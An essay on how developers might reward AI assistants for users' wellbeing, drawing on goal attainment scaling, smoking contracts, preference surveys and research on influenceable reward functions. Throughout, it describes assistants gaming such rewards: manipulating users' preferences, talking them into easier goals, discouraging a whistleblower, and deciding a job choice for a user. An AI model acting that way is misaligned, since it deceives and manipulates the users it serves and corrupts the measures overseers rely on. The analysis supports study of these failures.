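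A developer could limit the reward to relationships the user has said they want to strengthen. This would protect the woman if she had already decided to leave, but not if she were still undecided and the assistant could influence what she said she wanted.

### People who never agreed to be measured

Unlike measuring blood pressure, measuring a user's relationships involves collecting data about other people who haven't signed up for the assistant. A phone that detects conversation from sound also picks up colleagues, children and strangers on a train. In Elmer and Lodder's data, the software analysed sound on the phone and sent no audio to the researchers. That protects what people said, but the software still records that a conversation took place, and when. Combined with location, that record might be enough to identify the other person.

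Even people who volunteer for research often refuse this sort of measurement. Of the 280 participants in the German study, 67.5% agreed to share the required smartphone data, although all of them had joined a study about loneliness and would be paid. Some of those who agreed withheld their calls and text messages, which required their separate consent but not their friends' consent. A developer relying on such records would train its assistant on the social lives of the users most willing to share them, who may differ from other users.

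Stricter privacy also makes the reward less safe. If the system records only hours of conversation, with no names, it can't distinguish an evening with a sister from an evening with an abusive partner. To tell them apart, it would need to know who was present and how they treated each other, which means collecting much more data about people who haven't consented. A loneliness questionnaire avoids most of this data collection because the user answers only about their own life.

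## Goals set by the user and checked by someone else

Rewards based on step counts, payroll entries or hours of company apply the same standard to every user, including those with good reasons to want something else. A developer could avoid this by letting each user set a goal and having someone other than the assistant check whether the user reached it. The user would then decide what counts as success, and the assistant would get no reward for pleasant conversation alone.

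### A mode trained for long-term wellbeing

The opt-in mode that Anderson and colleagues propose comes close to this. Users would choose whether the assistant acts as a concierge that carries out requests, a collaborator that thinks with them, or a coach that challenges them. When the assistant disagreed, it would briefly explain why, citing the user's stated goals or the evidence, and the user could overrule it or change the goal. The provider would judge the mode by users' progress towards their goals, how much they regret their decisions, and follow-ups days or weeks later.

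They describe three ways to train it. The one that needs the fewest resources scores individual replies for behaviour that psychologists link to wellbeing, such as helping someone tolerate uncertainty or see another person's point of view. This provides a reward at every turn, but researchers would still have to show that high-scoring replies lead to better lives.

A more expensive method trains a second model to predict the eventual outcome from part of a conversation. Anderson and colleagues mention a technique called *potential-based shaping*, which adds each change in the prediction to the assistant's reward. In a simple version, if the prediction rises from 0.3 to 0.7 during a conversation, the assistant's reward increases by 0.4. At the end, the method subtracts 0.7 and adds the reward for the real outcome. The adjustments total −0.3 in this example, and they always total the negative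 of the starting prediction, so a conversation that only looks promising gains nothing overall. This protection disappears if the developer saves money by using the final prediction in place of the real outcome.

The method that needs the most data compares whole conversations. The developer asks users later how things turned out, then trains the assistant towards conversations that led to less regret or greater clarity. The developer doesn't have to work out which reply made the difference, but does have to collect outcomes for a great many conversations.

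Anderson and colleagues name two instruments for measuring outcomes, the PERMA Profiler and the Satisfaction with Life Scale. Both are questionnaires, and only the user can say whether they regret a decision. Anderson and colleagues also suggest outcomes specific to each decision or behaviour, some of which a third party could check, but they do not say who would.

Anderson and colleagues want follow-ups to be voluntary and to collect as little data as possible, and would use them for evaluation before training on them. They respond to the possible objection that long-term measurement is too noisy and intrusive by pointing out that companies already train on proxies such as engagement, which can affect people's lives without anyone auditing the effect. This is a good argument against using engagement as a reward, but it doesn't show that follow-ups would be a better reward.

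To guard against paternalism, they rely on the user being able to choose a role, see the reasons for any pushback and overrule it. They concede that defaults and labels can still steer people. A harder problem is that an assistant may justify its pushback with goals it helped the user form.

### Scoring conduct instead of outcomes

MIT's *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) scores an assistant's behaviour without any follow-up. One language model plays a user, the model under test replies for up to six turns, and a third model judges whether a particular behaviour occurred. The benchmark covers 460 desirable behaviours and 349 undesirable ones.

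Across 48,540 conversations, ten models showed the desirable behaviour 68.7% of the time and avoided the undesirable behaviour 53.1% of the time. They did worst at supporting people's learning, where they avoided undesirable behaviour in 16.3% of conversations. On *agency*, which includes leaving decisions to the user, they avoided it in 43.9%. The simulated users had instructions to push the models towards failure, so these rates don't describe ordinary use.

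In one ImpactBench conversation, a simulated user was choosing between a secure but stagnant job and a better one in another city, far from family and friends. GPT-5.6 Terra first offered a framework for comparing them. When the user became frustrated and demanded a definite answer, it replied, "Turn down this offer." Archiwaranguprok and colleagues treat this as a failure because the model made the choice for the user. A payroll record wouldn't show this failure because it doesn't include who chose the job. Researchers can't use ImpactBench to learn whether turning down the offer was a mistake, though, because a simulated user has no later outcomes to measure.

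Experts also disagree about what good conduct looks like. On four behaviours that several experts assessed, pairs of experts agreed 44% to 73% of the time. The automated judge matched the majority verdict in 83.3% of cases. A developer could train on its verdicts cheaply, but the chatbot that learned to talk users out of bookings did so even though its training included a judge that checked for harm.

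### A scale for each person

Mental health clinics faced the problem of comparing very different personal goals long before chatbots existed. In *Goal Attainment Scaling*, Kiresuk and Sherman (1968) objected to giving every patient the same tests regardless of what had brought them to the clinic. They quoted a clinician who complained, "I'm not trying to cure his Multiphasic!", meaning the patient's answers on a standard personality test.

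In their method, someone writes a five-level scale for each of the patient's goals before treatment begins. Zero is the most likely result, +2 is the best likely result and −2 is the worst. At least two levels must describe events clearly enough for a stranger to tell whether the patient is above or below them. For a patient who wants to depend less on his mother, one such event might be returning to school. After a set period, perhaps a year, a follow-up worker who took no part in the treatment scores each goal.

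The levels can refer to public records, such as arrests, or to what patients say about themselves, so the method allows external verification but does not require it.

Each goal also has a weight, w, for its importance. With x for the score on each goal, the combined score is:

T = 50 + 10 Σwᵢxᵢ / √[(1 − ρ)Σwᵢ² + ρ(Σwᵢ)²]

If the scales are realistic, each x averages zero across many patients and has a standard deviation of about 1. The square root is then the standard deviation of the weighted total, so T has an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, however many goals a patient has. The formula includes the correlation ρ because patients who do well on one goal tend to do well on others. Kiresuk and Sherman suggest setting ρ to 0.3.

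In *Goal Attainment Scaling (GAS) in Rehabilitation*, Turner-Stokes works through the case of a woman recovering from a stroke. Each goal's weight is its importance multiplied by its difficulty. The last two columns of the table show an invented alternative in which her therapists expect less.

| Where she started | Weight | Expected result | Score | Easier expected result | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
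| Shoulder pain of 8 out of 10 | 6 | Pain of 4 or 5 | +1 | Pain of 6 | +2 |
| Pain wakes her two or three times a night | 6 | Once a night | 0 | No more than twice | +1 |
| Needs help to dress her upper body | 4 | Dresses unaided | 0 | Needs less help | +1 |
| Cannot drive | 2 | Drives an adapted car | −1 | Passes a driving assessment | 0 |

The square root is √(0.7 × 92 + 0.3 × 324), or 12.7. She started at −1 on every goal, which gives a score of 50 − 180/12.7, or 35.8. By the end her weighted total was 6 − 2 = 4, which gives 50 + 40/12.7, or 53.1. She had passed her driving assessment, but her adapted car had not arrived, so she lost points for a delay that neither she nor her therapists could control.

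With the easier goals, the weighted total is 22 and the score is 67.3. Her pain and sleep are the same, and she is waiting for the same car, but her score is 14 points higher. Rewarding the change from her starting score would not prevent this, because she still starts one level below the expected result on every goal.

### Catching easy goals

Turner-Stokes suggests checking the average score across many patients. It should be near 50 if goals are realistic, and a team that sets cautious goals will score higher. This is a useful check on clinicians who are trying to predict accurately. It works less well for an assistant trained to raise the score, because an average of 60 could mean that the assistant helps people more or talks them into easier goals.

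The original design has a better safeguard, because a person or committee sets the goals before the patient is randomly assigned to a treatment. Easy goals then raise the scores of every treatment, so they don't favour any of them. A developer could copy this by having a separate interviewer help users write their scales, then randomly assigning each user to a version of the assistant. The goals would still need to be hard enough that not everyone reaches +2, or the comparison couldn't show any difference between versions.

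Kiresuk and Sherman also preferred not to tell therapists the chosen goals, because therapists might concentrate on those goals at the expense of general improvement. Hiding the goals from an assistant would defeat much of its purpose, because users want help with the goals they have named. Setting goals together also seems useful in itself. *Goal-Attainment Scaling as a Method for Evaluating Mental Health Programs* finds that it helps to structure therapy, but warns that over-optimism about treatment can distort the scores and suggests external checks. Turner-Stokes cites emerging evidence that patients are more likely to reach goals they helped to set.

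Clinicians have also found the full method slow. At Turner-Stokes's hospital, staff define only the expected result in advance, and at the end the team and patient agree how far the patient exceeded it or fell short. When the unit checked this shortcut against the full scales, it was 86% to 92% accurate. If an assistant took the team's place, it could negotiate its own score. Turner-Stokes compares goal attainment scaling to measuring with a piece of elastic, and recommends using standard measures alongside it.

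### Smokers who bet on themselves

A urine test leaves much less room for interpretation. *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is* (Giné, Karlan and Zinman, 2010) tested a contract for people in the Philippines who wanted to stop smoking. Smokers paid their own money into a bank account for six months, and in most cases a bank employee came each week to collect it. To get the money back, they then had to pass a urine test for nicotine and cotinine, a substance the body makes from nicotine. If they failed or didn't take the test, all of the money went to charity.

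The bank's staff approached smokers in the street and enrolled 2,000 in the study. They offered the contract to 781 of these smokers, chosen at random, and 83 (11%) signed. Signers staked an average of about 550 pesos ($11), roughly a fifth of a month's income. Some of the other smokers received cards with pictures of diseased lungs or bad teeth, which had no detectable effect.

| | Six months | Twelve months |
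|---|---|---|
| Notice before the test | Up to four weeks | A day or two |
| Signers' money at stake | Yes | No |
| Signers who passed, out of 83 | 29 | 21 |
| Effect of the offer on the pass rate | +3.3 to +5.8 points | +3.4 to +5.7 points |

The effects are differences between everyone who received the offer, including those who refused it, and smokers who received neither the offer nor the cards. They therefore can't be explained by the people who signed being more motivated. At twelve months, about 9% to 15% of the comparison group passed the test. The ranges come from different assumptions about people who weren't tested, about four in ten of the sample by then.

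The six-month test is weaker evidence of lasting change than the surprise test at twelve months, because someone could pass it by not smoking for a few days. Nobody had much time to prepare for the surprise test or any money to lose by failing it. Of the 29 signers who passed at six months, 15 failed at twelve. Some may have stopped only for the first test, while others may have quit and later relapsed.

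The size of the effect is less certain. An increase of 3.5 percentage points among 781 people means about 27 extra non-smokers, but only 21 signers passed at twelve months, and some of them would probably have quit anyway. The offer may have encouraged some people who refused the contract, as Giné and colleagues suggest, or chance may have inflated the estimate. The margin of error runs from about zero to seven points. The paper discloses that Karlan was president of stickK, a company that offers such contracts online.

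The test strips were imperfect too. The manufacturer's figures suggest that they miss about 3% of smokers, but the bank's own trial found that they missed many more. Even an accurate strip detects only recent nicotine use, so someone who has cut down from twenty cigarettes a day to five still fails, as does someone who has switched to nicotine patches.

A test also cannot show why a particular person stopped. In interviews three years after the contracts began, two successful signers said they would eventually have quit anyway. A third stayed off cigarettes for a year and then relapsed. She worked in a bar where customers kept offering her cigarettes, and during the programme she had refused them because she was afraid of losing her savings.

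An assistant rewarded for test results could still coach people to stop smoking for just the few days before a scheduled test, so surprise tests would be essential. With surprise tests, it would have few ways to raise the score without getting people to quit. But most goals have no chemical marker, and few are as uncontroversial as quitting smoking. About 72% of the smokers in the study said they wanted to stop at some point in their lives. An assistant that helps someone choose between law school and a gardening business has much more influence over what they end up wanting than one that helps a smoker quit.

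### Influence over what people want

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, analyse this problem formally. They write θ for everything about a person that affects how they judge what an AI system does, including their preferences, beliefs and emotions. The system's actions can change θ as well as the person's circumstances. Training usually maximises a sum of rewards over time:

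Σ R_θ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)

Here, s is the situation, a is the system's action, and R_θ is the rating a person in state θ would give that action and its result. If θ changes, someone has to decide which version of the person does the rating. The paper compares eight answers, and the table lists five of them.

| Whose judgement counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| The person at each moment | The system gains by making people easier to satisfy |
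| The person at the end | Nothing the person wanted earlier counts |
| The person at the start | Outdated wishes remain in force |
| The person as they would have been without the system | The system gets no credit for improving someone's values |
| Every version of the person, all of whom must do at least as well as without the system | The system may have to do nothing |

In one example, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories but would come to want them if he saw them. Showing him one scores −100 the first time and +100 each time after that. If the system counts his rating at each moment, repeatedly showing him conspiracy theories gives a positive total from the third step onwards. Training on only the next step or two would prevent this influence. But other kinds of influence, such as clickbait, are rewarded only when the system ignores the future.

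Judging the assistant by how the user feels at the end is no safer. Suppose Alice asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for junk food. An assistant trained on her future satisfaction learns that soothing her worries about her health works better than holding her to the plan. She ends up eating badly but feeling content, which would have horrified her when she made the request. This outcome would count as a success in a follow-up about regret, one of the signals that Anderson and colleagues propose.

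A developer can't tell from the ratings alone which influence is bad. Carroll and colleagues point out that a different story with the same mathematical structure can make the influence seem welcome. Suppose Bob starts out believing the conspiracy theories, hates the first evidence against them and is later glad to have seen it. The ratings could be identical in both stories, so the developer has to make a moral judgement about the influence itself.

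### Fixing goals or letting people change them

The simplest safeguard is to have users write down their goals before they first talk to the assistant, so that it can't persuade them to choose easy ones. But the assistant would then keep serving those goals even if the user's goals changed. Carroll and colleagues describe Derek, who wants above all to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that serves his original goal would push him into poetry and keep him there.

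Early goals can also be bad, as when someone comes to a therapy chatbot wanting it to support their unhealthy beliefs. This safeguard also works fully only once, because a user who sets new goals a year later will have spent that year talking to the assistant. Carroll and colleagues similarly note that when a system is retrained on fresh preferences, a person it has already influenced may ask for more of the same.

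An independent judge is more helpful for checking results than wishes. A judge can confirm that someone passed an exam and can question a goal that looks too easy, but judges have their own values. Kiresuk and Sherman expected that staff might choose goals they knew were achievable over what patients wanted, or impose middle-class values on patients. They proposed also recording patients' own wishes so that others could see the conflict. This works when the patient and the clinic disagree openly, but not when an assistant has talked someone out of an ambition, because that person will sincerely tell the judge they no longer want it.

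Anderson and colleagues therefore seem right that people must be free to change their goals, but the developer still has to decide how a change affects the reward. Suppose a woman has a 30% chance of getting the nursing qualification she is working towards, and could switch to a short course she has a 90% chance of finishing.

| Scoring rule after a change | Expected score if she continues | If she switches | What the assistant gains from |
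|---|---|---|---|
| The new goal replaces the old one | 0.3 | 0.9 | Talking her into the short course |
| The old goal still counts | 0.3 | 0 | Talking her out of switching |
| She leaves the average | 0.3 | No score | Getting likely failures to switch |
| She scores her earlier chance of success | 0.3 | 0.3 | Neither |

Counting the old goal would reward the assistant for keeping her in nursing even after she found she couldn't bear the work. Dropping her from the average is a form of selection, because the average rises when people who are likely to fail change their goals.

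The last rule looks best, but it depends on an accurate estimate of her chance of qualifying. If a model overestimates that chance at 50%, the assistant gains 0.2 by encouraging her to switch. The assistant could also learn to make her progress look promising just before suggesting a change. Even with perfect estimates, it would get no reward for helping her discover that nursing is wrong for her, which might be the most valuable thing a coach could do.

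The assistant could avoid favouring the old goal or the new one by acting only in ways that leave every version of the person at least as well off as they would be without it. The woman might welcome help with her debts or her sleep whether she wants to nurse or take the short course. But this rule could prevent the assistant from helping with either course, which is what she asked for. Carroll and colleagues accept that the rule is often too cautious to be practical. They are still cautiously optimistic, because people help one another acceptably without a settled theory of which of a person's wishes should count when that person changes.

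A developer could also measure the assistant's influence on users' goals without rewarding or penalising it in training. It could randomly assign users to two versions of the assistant and compare how often and in which direction they change their goals. If users of one version gave up degrees for short courses twice as often as users of the other, that version would probably be influencing them. Someone with no stake in the answer could then ask a sample of those users why they switched, preferably after a few weeks away from the assistant.

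## National lists of wellbeing indicators and what people say they care about

Users who set their own goals each decide what counts, whereas governments and standards bodies have written single lists of what matters in everybody's life. Google's health age covers only health, but these lists extend to housing, friendship and political rights. The governments and bodies that wrote them all chose to keep asking people how their lives were going, even though any set of objective indicators that could stand in for a good life would probably look like one of these lists.

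### Three official lists

In 2008, the French president, Nicolas Sarkozy, asked the economists Joseph Stiglitz, Amartya Sen and Jean-Paul Fitoussi to lead a commission on what governments should measure besides economic output. Their 2009 report points out that traffic jams can raise GDP by making people burn more petrol, without improving anyone's life. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, launched its own framework in 2011 and now divides current wellbeing into 11 dimensions.

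The third list is about AI. *IEEE 7010* (Schiff and Ayesh, 2020) introduces a standard from the engineering association IEEE for assessing how AI systems affect wellbeing. The standard is for people who design, deploy and buy these systems. It is a recommended practice, so nobody has to follow it. A developer chooses relevant indicators, collects data on them and uses the results to improve the product.

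| List | Conditions of life | People's own view of their lives |
|---|---|---|
| Stiglitz, Sen and Fitoussi | Living standards, health, education, work and other activities, political voice, social connections, environment, insecurity | Life evaluation and feelings, measured alongside the rest |
| OECD | Income and wealth, work and job quality, housing, health, knowledge and skills, environmental quality, safety, work-life balance, social connections, civic engagement | Subjective wellbeing, the eleventh dimension |
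| IEEE 7010 | Includes community, culture, education, economy, environment, government, health and work | Includes life satisfaction, feelings and psychological wellbeing |

The commission kept subjective measures partly because a long philosophical tradition treats people as the best judges of their own lives. It wanted objective measures too, because it thought good conditions matter for more than their effect on people's feelings. The OECD's *Measuring subjective well-being* gives a more practical reason for including subjective ones, which is that people's assessments of their lives can follow a different trend from other measures of progress. A government that tracked only incomes and life expectancy wouldn't notice if people were becoming more miserable. By 2023, 20 of the 27 national wellbeing initiatives in OECD countries included subjective measures.

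The left-hand column also includes self-reported measures. One of the OECD's measures of social connections is the share of people who say they have friends or relatives they can count on in times of trouble.

### What makes a life go well

Philosophers disagree about why these things belong on a list. Derek Parfit set out the main positions in 1984. On *experience* theories, a life goes well to the extent that it feels good to the person living it. On *desire* theories, it goes well to the extent that the person gets what they want. On *objective-list* theories, some things, such as knowledge and friendship, are good for people whether or not they enjoy or want them.

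The best-known argument against experience theories of wellbeing is Robert Nozick's 1974 thought experiment about a machine that could give you the experience of writing a great novel or making a friend while you float in a tank. Many people say they wouldn't plug in, which suggests that they want to do these things, not just feel as if they had. The argument isn't conclusive, because some of that reluctance may be fear of the unfamiliar. But it explains what seems wrong with an assistant that makes a lonely man feel popular when his friends have stopped calling.

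Desire theories can easily explain this case, since the man wants real friends. They have trouble with desires that seem to have nothing to do with a person's own life. In Parfit's example, you meet a stranger who is ill and strongly hope they recover. They do, but you never hear about it. Your desire has come true, yet it is hard to believe your life has gone better. People also want things because they are misinformed, so many desire theorists count only the desires a person would have if they knew the facts, which are much harder to observe.

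In an objective-list theory, "objective" means that the value of a thing doesn't depend on the person's attitude to it, not that others can record it as they can record pay or blood test results. Friendship is on most philosophers' lists, for example, but no public register records it. And someone who thinks only pleasure matters could still use hospital records as evidence of pain. A developer can't avoid the philosophical dispute by collecting better records, because the dispute is about what the records should be evidence of.

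### Contentment in bad conditions

The main objection to relying on people's own judgement is that they get used to deprivation. Sen illustrated this with a survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine began. Among widowers, 48.5% described themselves as ill or in indifferent health, compared with 2.5% of widows. The widows were very unlikely to have been so much healthier. Sen argued that they had learned to expect little and so had less to complain about.

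The philosopher Martha Nussbaum described a similar case in 2000. Jayamma, who carried bricks at a kiln in southern India, earned less than the men there and had no chance of promotion, but did not seem to think this was wrong. Philosophers call such attitudes *adapted preferences*. They are a problem for desire theories as well as experience theories, because under a desire theory, someone who has stopped wanting fair pay loses nothing by not getting it. An assistant could produce the same contentment by persuading users to expect less.

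Nussbaum proposed a list of ten central *capabilities*, including health, bodily safety, friendship, play and control over one's surroundings. A capability is a real opportunity to do or be something. In Sen's example, a person who fasts and a person who starves may eat equally little, but only the first could have eaten. Listing opportunities leaves people free to turn them down, but it also makes the list harder to use as a reward, because records usually show what someone did and not what else they could have done.

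Critics reply that any outside list lets some people overrule others about their own lives, and disability is the strongest example. In 1999, Gary Albrecht and Patrick Devlieger reported that, in interviews with 153 disabled people, about 54% of those with serious and lasting disabilities rated their quality of life as good or excellent. In 2011, Marie-Aurélie Bruno and co-authors surveyed people with locked-in syndrome, who are conscious but almost completely paralysed. Of the 65 who rated their wellbeing, 47 said they were happy and 18 said they were unhappy. Only about half of those approached took part, so happier people may be overrepresented, but even a much lower share would surprise most people.

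The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes argued in 2009 that dismissing disabled people's contentment as adaptation is circular, because we would only call it a distortion if we already believed that disability made their lives bad. However, Richard Lucas followed people in Germany and Britain before and after they became disabled, and found in 2007 that their life satisfaction fell on average and recovered little. This is compatible with disabled people's reports that their lives are good, since someone can be less satisfied than before and still think their life is good.

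Sen's example is convincing because a doctor could have examined the widows and independently checked their answers. No examination can establish that a paralysed man who says he is happy is wrong about his life as a whole. Evidence of adaptation therefore seems a good reason to look into someone's health, pay and options, and to tell them about any options they don't know of, but it is a poor reason to replace their answer with a score.

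### Agreement across US states

The choice between objective and subjective measures would matter less if the two nearly always agreed. Oswald and Wu (2010) compared them across the 50 US states in *Objective Confirmation of Subjective Measures of Human Well-being*.

Their objective measure was a ranking of states that other economists had published in 2003. It relies on the idea that people pay to live in pleasant places. If two states offer the same work but one has better weather and less crime, people will move there until lower wages and higher housing prices cancel out the advantage. Economists can therefore use wages and housing prices to estimate what each feature is worth, then add up the values for each state. The ranking doesn't use surveys of how people feel, but its weights still come from people's choices.

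The subjective measure was life satisfaction, which about 1.3 million people rated on a four-point scale between 2005 and 2008. Oswald and Wu adjusted the ratings for income, age, marital status, unemployment and other personal characteristics. The correlation between the two measures was 0.6, and New York came last on both. This is good evidence that answers about life satisfaction contain real information, because random or thoughtless answers wouldn't correlate with wages and house prices.

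It is much weaker evidence about any one person. Moving from the bottom to the top of the objective ranking was associated with a rise of only about 0.06 points on the four-point scale. Averaging over thousands of people in each state removes most of the variation due to marriage, health and temperament, and leaves the small part that the states account for. The state averages have a standard deviation of about 0.03 points. If we assume, plausibly, that individual answers have a standard deviation of 0.6 points, the correlation between a person's satisfaction and their state's rank is about 0.03, compared with 0.6 for the state averages. Even with all personal characteristics included, the equation explained only 11.5% of the variation in satisfaction between people.

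For a reward to work, the two measures would also have to move together when an assistant changes someone's life. A comparison of states can't show whether they do, because it doesn't follow anyone over time. Wyoming came first in the objective ranking, so an assistant rewarded for how high its users' states rank could advise all New Yorkers to move there, even those whose children and friends are in New York. As with payroll entries, the two measures might also agree less once somebody was rewarded for raising either one.

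### Choosing between lives

Asking people to choose between different lives can also show what a list misses. In *Would you choose to be happy?*, Adler, Dolan and Kavetsos (2017) asked people in the UK and the US to compare lives that differed in happiness, income, physical health, family, career success and education. Nearly 13,000 people took part, according to an earlier version of the paper. They valued happiness highly but would give some of it up for other things. Health mattered about as much as happiness, and wealth, success and education mattered much less, according to LSE's short summary of the study.

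*Would you choose to be happy?* also describes an experiment that Daniel Benjamin, Ori Heffetz, Miles Kimball and Alex Rees-Jones published in 2012. One choice was between a job paying $80,000 that allowed 7.5 hours of sleep a night and a job paying $140,000 that allowed six. The researchers asked people which job they would choose and which would make them happier. The two answers usually matched. When they didn't, some people explained that they would be happier in one job but their families would be happier if they took the better-paid one, Rees-Jones said in a statement quoted in Live Science's *Most Choose Cash Over Happiness, Study Shows*. A sleep tracker or a mood questionnaire would not show that such a person had chosen well.

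Two later projects used much longer lists. Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012), in *Beyond Happiness and Satisfaction*, collected 136 aspects of wellbeing from philosophy, psychology and economics. About 4,600 Americans then chose between pairs of options, each described only by which aspects would be slightly, somewhat or much higher. Their own and their family's wellbeing mattered most, while life satisfaction came 11th and sleep quality 77th.

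Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *What Do People Want?*, made the choices more precise. People first rated 126 aspects of their own lives from 0 to 100. They then chose between small changes from those starting points, such as four more points of one thing or five more of another. The researchers assume that a person chooses aspect j over aspect k, apart from random error, when

Mⱼ × Δⱼ > Mₖ × Δₖ

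Here Δ is the size of the change offered and M is how much that person values one more point, which economists call *marginal utility*. Someone who prefers two more points of financial security to six more points of excitement values a point of security more than three times as much as a point of excitement.

The main results come from 896 people, who made about 640 choices each. Aspects of family, money and health had the highest values, typically 5 to 20 times the average. For parents, a point of their children's health was worth 67 times the average aspect. A point of life satisfaction was worth only about twice the average.

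That last figure may understate how much people care about life satisfaction. Respondents had to imagine it rising while everything else stayed the same, which is odd because people usually become more satisfied when something else improves. People may also have answered as they thought they should. Status came near the bottom of both surveys, although other research suggests that people care about it quite a lot. In the 2025 survey, differences in how embarrassing each aspect would be to want explained about 15% of the variation in value, which leaves most of the ranking intact. If people did answer according to what they would like to want, their answers may guide an assistant better than their clicks would.

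### Valued things that nobody records

The table shows some aspects from the 2012 survey with the closest external record a developer could use. The ranks are out of 108.

| Aspect | Rank | Closest record | What the record leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wellbeing of oneself and one's family | 1 | Relatives' medical and payroll records | How the relatives feel, and whether they agreed to this |
| Being a good, moral person | 4 | Criminal record | Lies, kindness and betrayals that aren't crimes |
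| Mental health | 7 | Prescriptions and clinic visits | People who suffer without seeking help |
| Freedom to choose among many options | 9 | Savings and legal rights | Whether a partner or parent would allow it |
| A life with meaning and value | 10 | None | Everything |
| Quality of sleep | 77 | Wrist tracker | Time spent lying still but awake |

Records are better at measuring health, which came third in the survey, and financial security, which came sixth. Medical files and bank balances capture a fair amount of both. But a developer who used every available record would still leave out much of what respondents ranked highest.

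These omissions can make a reward favor bad advice. Suppose a nurse discovers that her hospital is hiding dangerous mistakes, and she asks an assistant whether to report it. If she does, she may lose her job, sleep badly for months and fall out with colleagues. The records would include these harms, but not the patients she protected or her clear conscience. An assistant rewarded on those records would learn to discourage her from reporting the hospital.

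The right weight for morality is less clear than its high rank suggests. "Being a good, moral person and living according to personal values" ranked fourth in 2012, but in the 2025 survey doing one's duty ranked 103rd out of 126 and feeling generous ranked 107th. These aspects differ, and neither sample was representative of Americans, but the gap shows that weights can depend heavily on how a survey words the item.

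### Two lives and two sets of weights

Even if a developer had accurate measures of everything, it would still have to add them up. In an invented example, a woman is choosing between a job in a distant city that pays $80,000 and one near her parents that pays $50,000. Scores run from 0 to 100, and an income of $100,000 scores 100.

| | Weights A | Weights B | City job | Job near parents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
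| Income | 0.5 | 0.3 | 80 | 50 |
| Health | 0.3 | 0.3 | 60 | 65 |
| Family life | 0.2 | 0.4 | 40 | 75 |
| **Total with weights A** | | | **66** | **59.5** |
| **Total with weights B** | | | **58** | **64.5** |

Both sets of weights are reasonable. Someone with debts might choose A, because money would give her more options later. Someone whose father is ill might choose B. If the weight on health stays at 0.3, the job near her parents is better whenever family life has a weight above 0.3. Checking the data would not settle which job she should take, because the data are the same under both sets of weights.

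The choice of scale matters as much as the weights. If an income of $200,000 counts as 100, her income scores fall to 40 and 25. With weights A, the city job now scores 46 and the job near her parents 47, so the order reverses even though the weights are the same. Benjamin and colleagues compare this to asking whether people value watermelons more than grapes, which depends on whether one compares them by the piece or by the pound. In the 2025 survey, measuring each aspect in standard deviations instead of points barely changed the ranking, so the problem isn't always serious. But the aspects in that survey differed enormously in value, and many real decisions involve smaller differences.

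### Who should set the weights

Governments can mostly avoid deciding how much weight each aspect of wellbeing should get. Stiglitz, Sen and Fitoussi recommended publishing the separate measures along with the data that others would need to combine them. The OECD's Better Life Index lets visitors to its website choose their own weights and see how countries compare. Politicians and voters can then argue about whether cleaner air matters more than higher wages. A developer training an assistant has to combine the measures, because training requires a single number. Combining them involves choosing weights, even if the developer never discusses them, and any aspect left out gets a weight of zero.

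One way to avoid choosing weights is to ask people how satisfied they are with their lives overall, which leaves the weighing to them. In *Using Subjective Well-being as a Headline Indicator in Dashboards*, Burger, Courchesne and colleagues (2026) argue that governments should make subjective wellbeing their central measure of progress, alongside measures of people's conditions. This is attractive for a national survey because respondents don't have an assistant trained to raise their answers. Using life satisfaction as an assistant's reward brings back the problem that the assistant could influence what people say. It would also miss things people would give up some satisfaction for, such as their children's future.

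If a developer does use a list, the weights could come from experts or from surveys of what people prefer. Benjamin and colleagues concede that the preferences people state in surveys are biased, but still prefer them to the opinions of researchers and policymakers about what others should care about. This seems right for choices that mainly affect the person making them. Experts know much more than most people about what high blood pressure does to the heart, but not about how much time with friends is worth giving up to lower it.

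Using the public's average weights would be more democratic but wouldn't solve the problem. Suppose half of an assistant's users have weights A and the other half weights B. The average weight is 0.4 for income and 0.3 each for health and family life, and both jobs in the example score 62. An assistant rewarded with the average would earn the same reward for either job, although every user would prefer one of them by 6.5 points. It could then recommend whichever job is easier to persuade people to take.

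Using different weights for men and women, or for young and old, would not help a developer much either. In the 2025 survey, preferences varied far more within such groups than between them. The 2012 survey did find some large gaps between groups. For example, a sense of purpose ranked ninth among people who regularly attended religious services and seventy-second among others. But the researchers picked out the largest gaps from many comparisons, so chance probably exaggerated some of them.

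The remaining option is to ask each user what they care about, as with goals that users set for themselves. But the first part of the 2025 survey alone took a typical participant 36 minutes, and few people would answer 640 questions before asking an assistant for help. A developer could instead ask about a dozen broad aspects of wellbeing, which would give a rougher estimate.

The answers would also go out of date. For many aspects in the 2025 survey, people who had less of something valued a further point more, so someone who has just paid off a loan may care less about the next pay rise. *Better the devil you know* (Adler, Dolan and colleagues, 2021) seems to point the other way. When 4,000 people chose between happy lives and healthy ones, happier people were more likely to choose the happy lives and healthier people the healthy ones. Both findings may be right, because wanting a little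 more of what one lacks is different from preferring a whole life like one's own. In either case, an assistant that changes a person's life also changes the weights that person would use to judge the assistant, so someone independent would need to ask again from time to time.

Users shouldn't have full control over the weights. A father may decide that his career matters more than his own sleep, but he shouldn't be able to give his children's safety a weight of zero. Such limits protect other people, so they are a matter for law and public debate. Someone also has to choose which aspects of life to list and what counts as 100 on each scale. A company that earns money when people use its assistant more has a conflict of interest, so it shouldn't make those choices alone. An independent body could publish the list and the scales, and let users set the weights within the limits.
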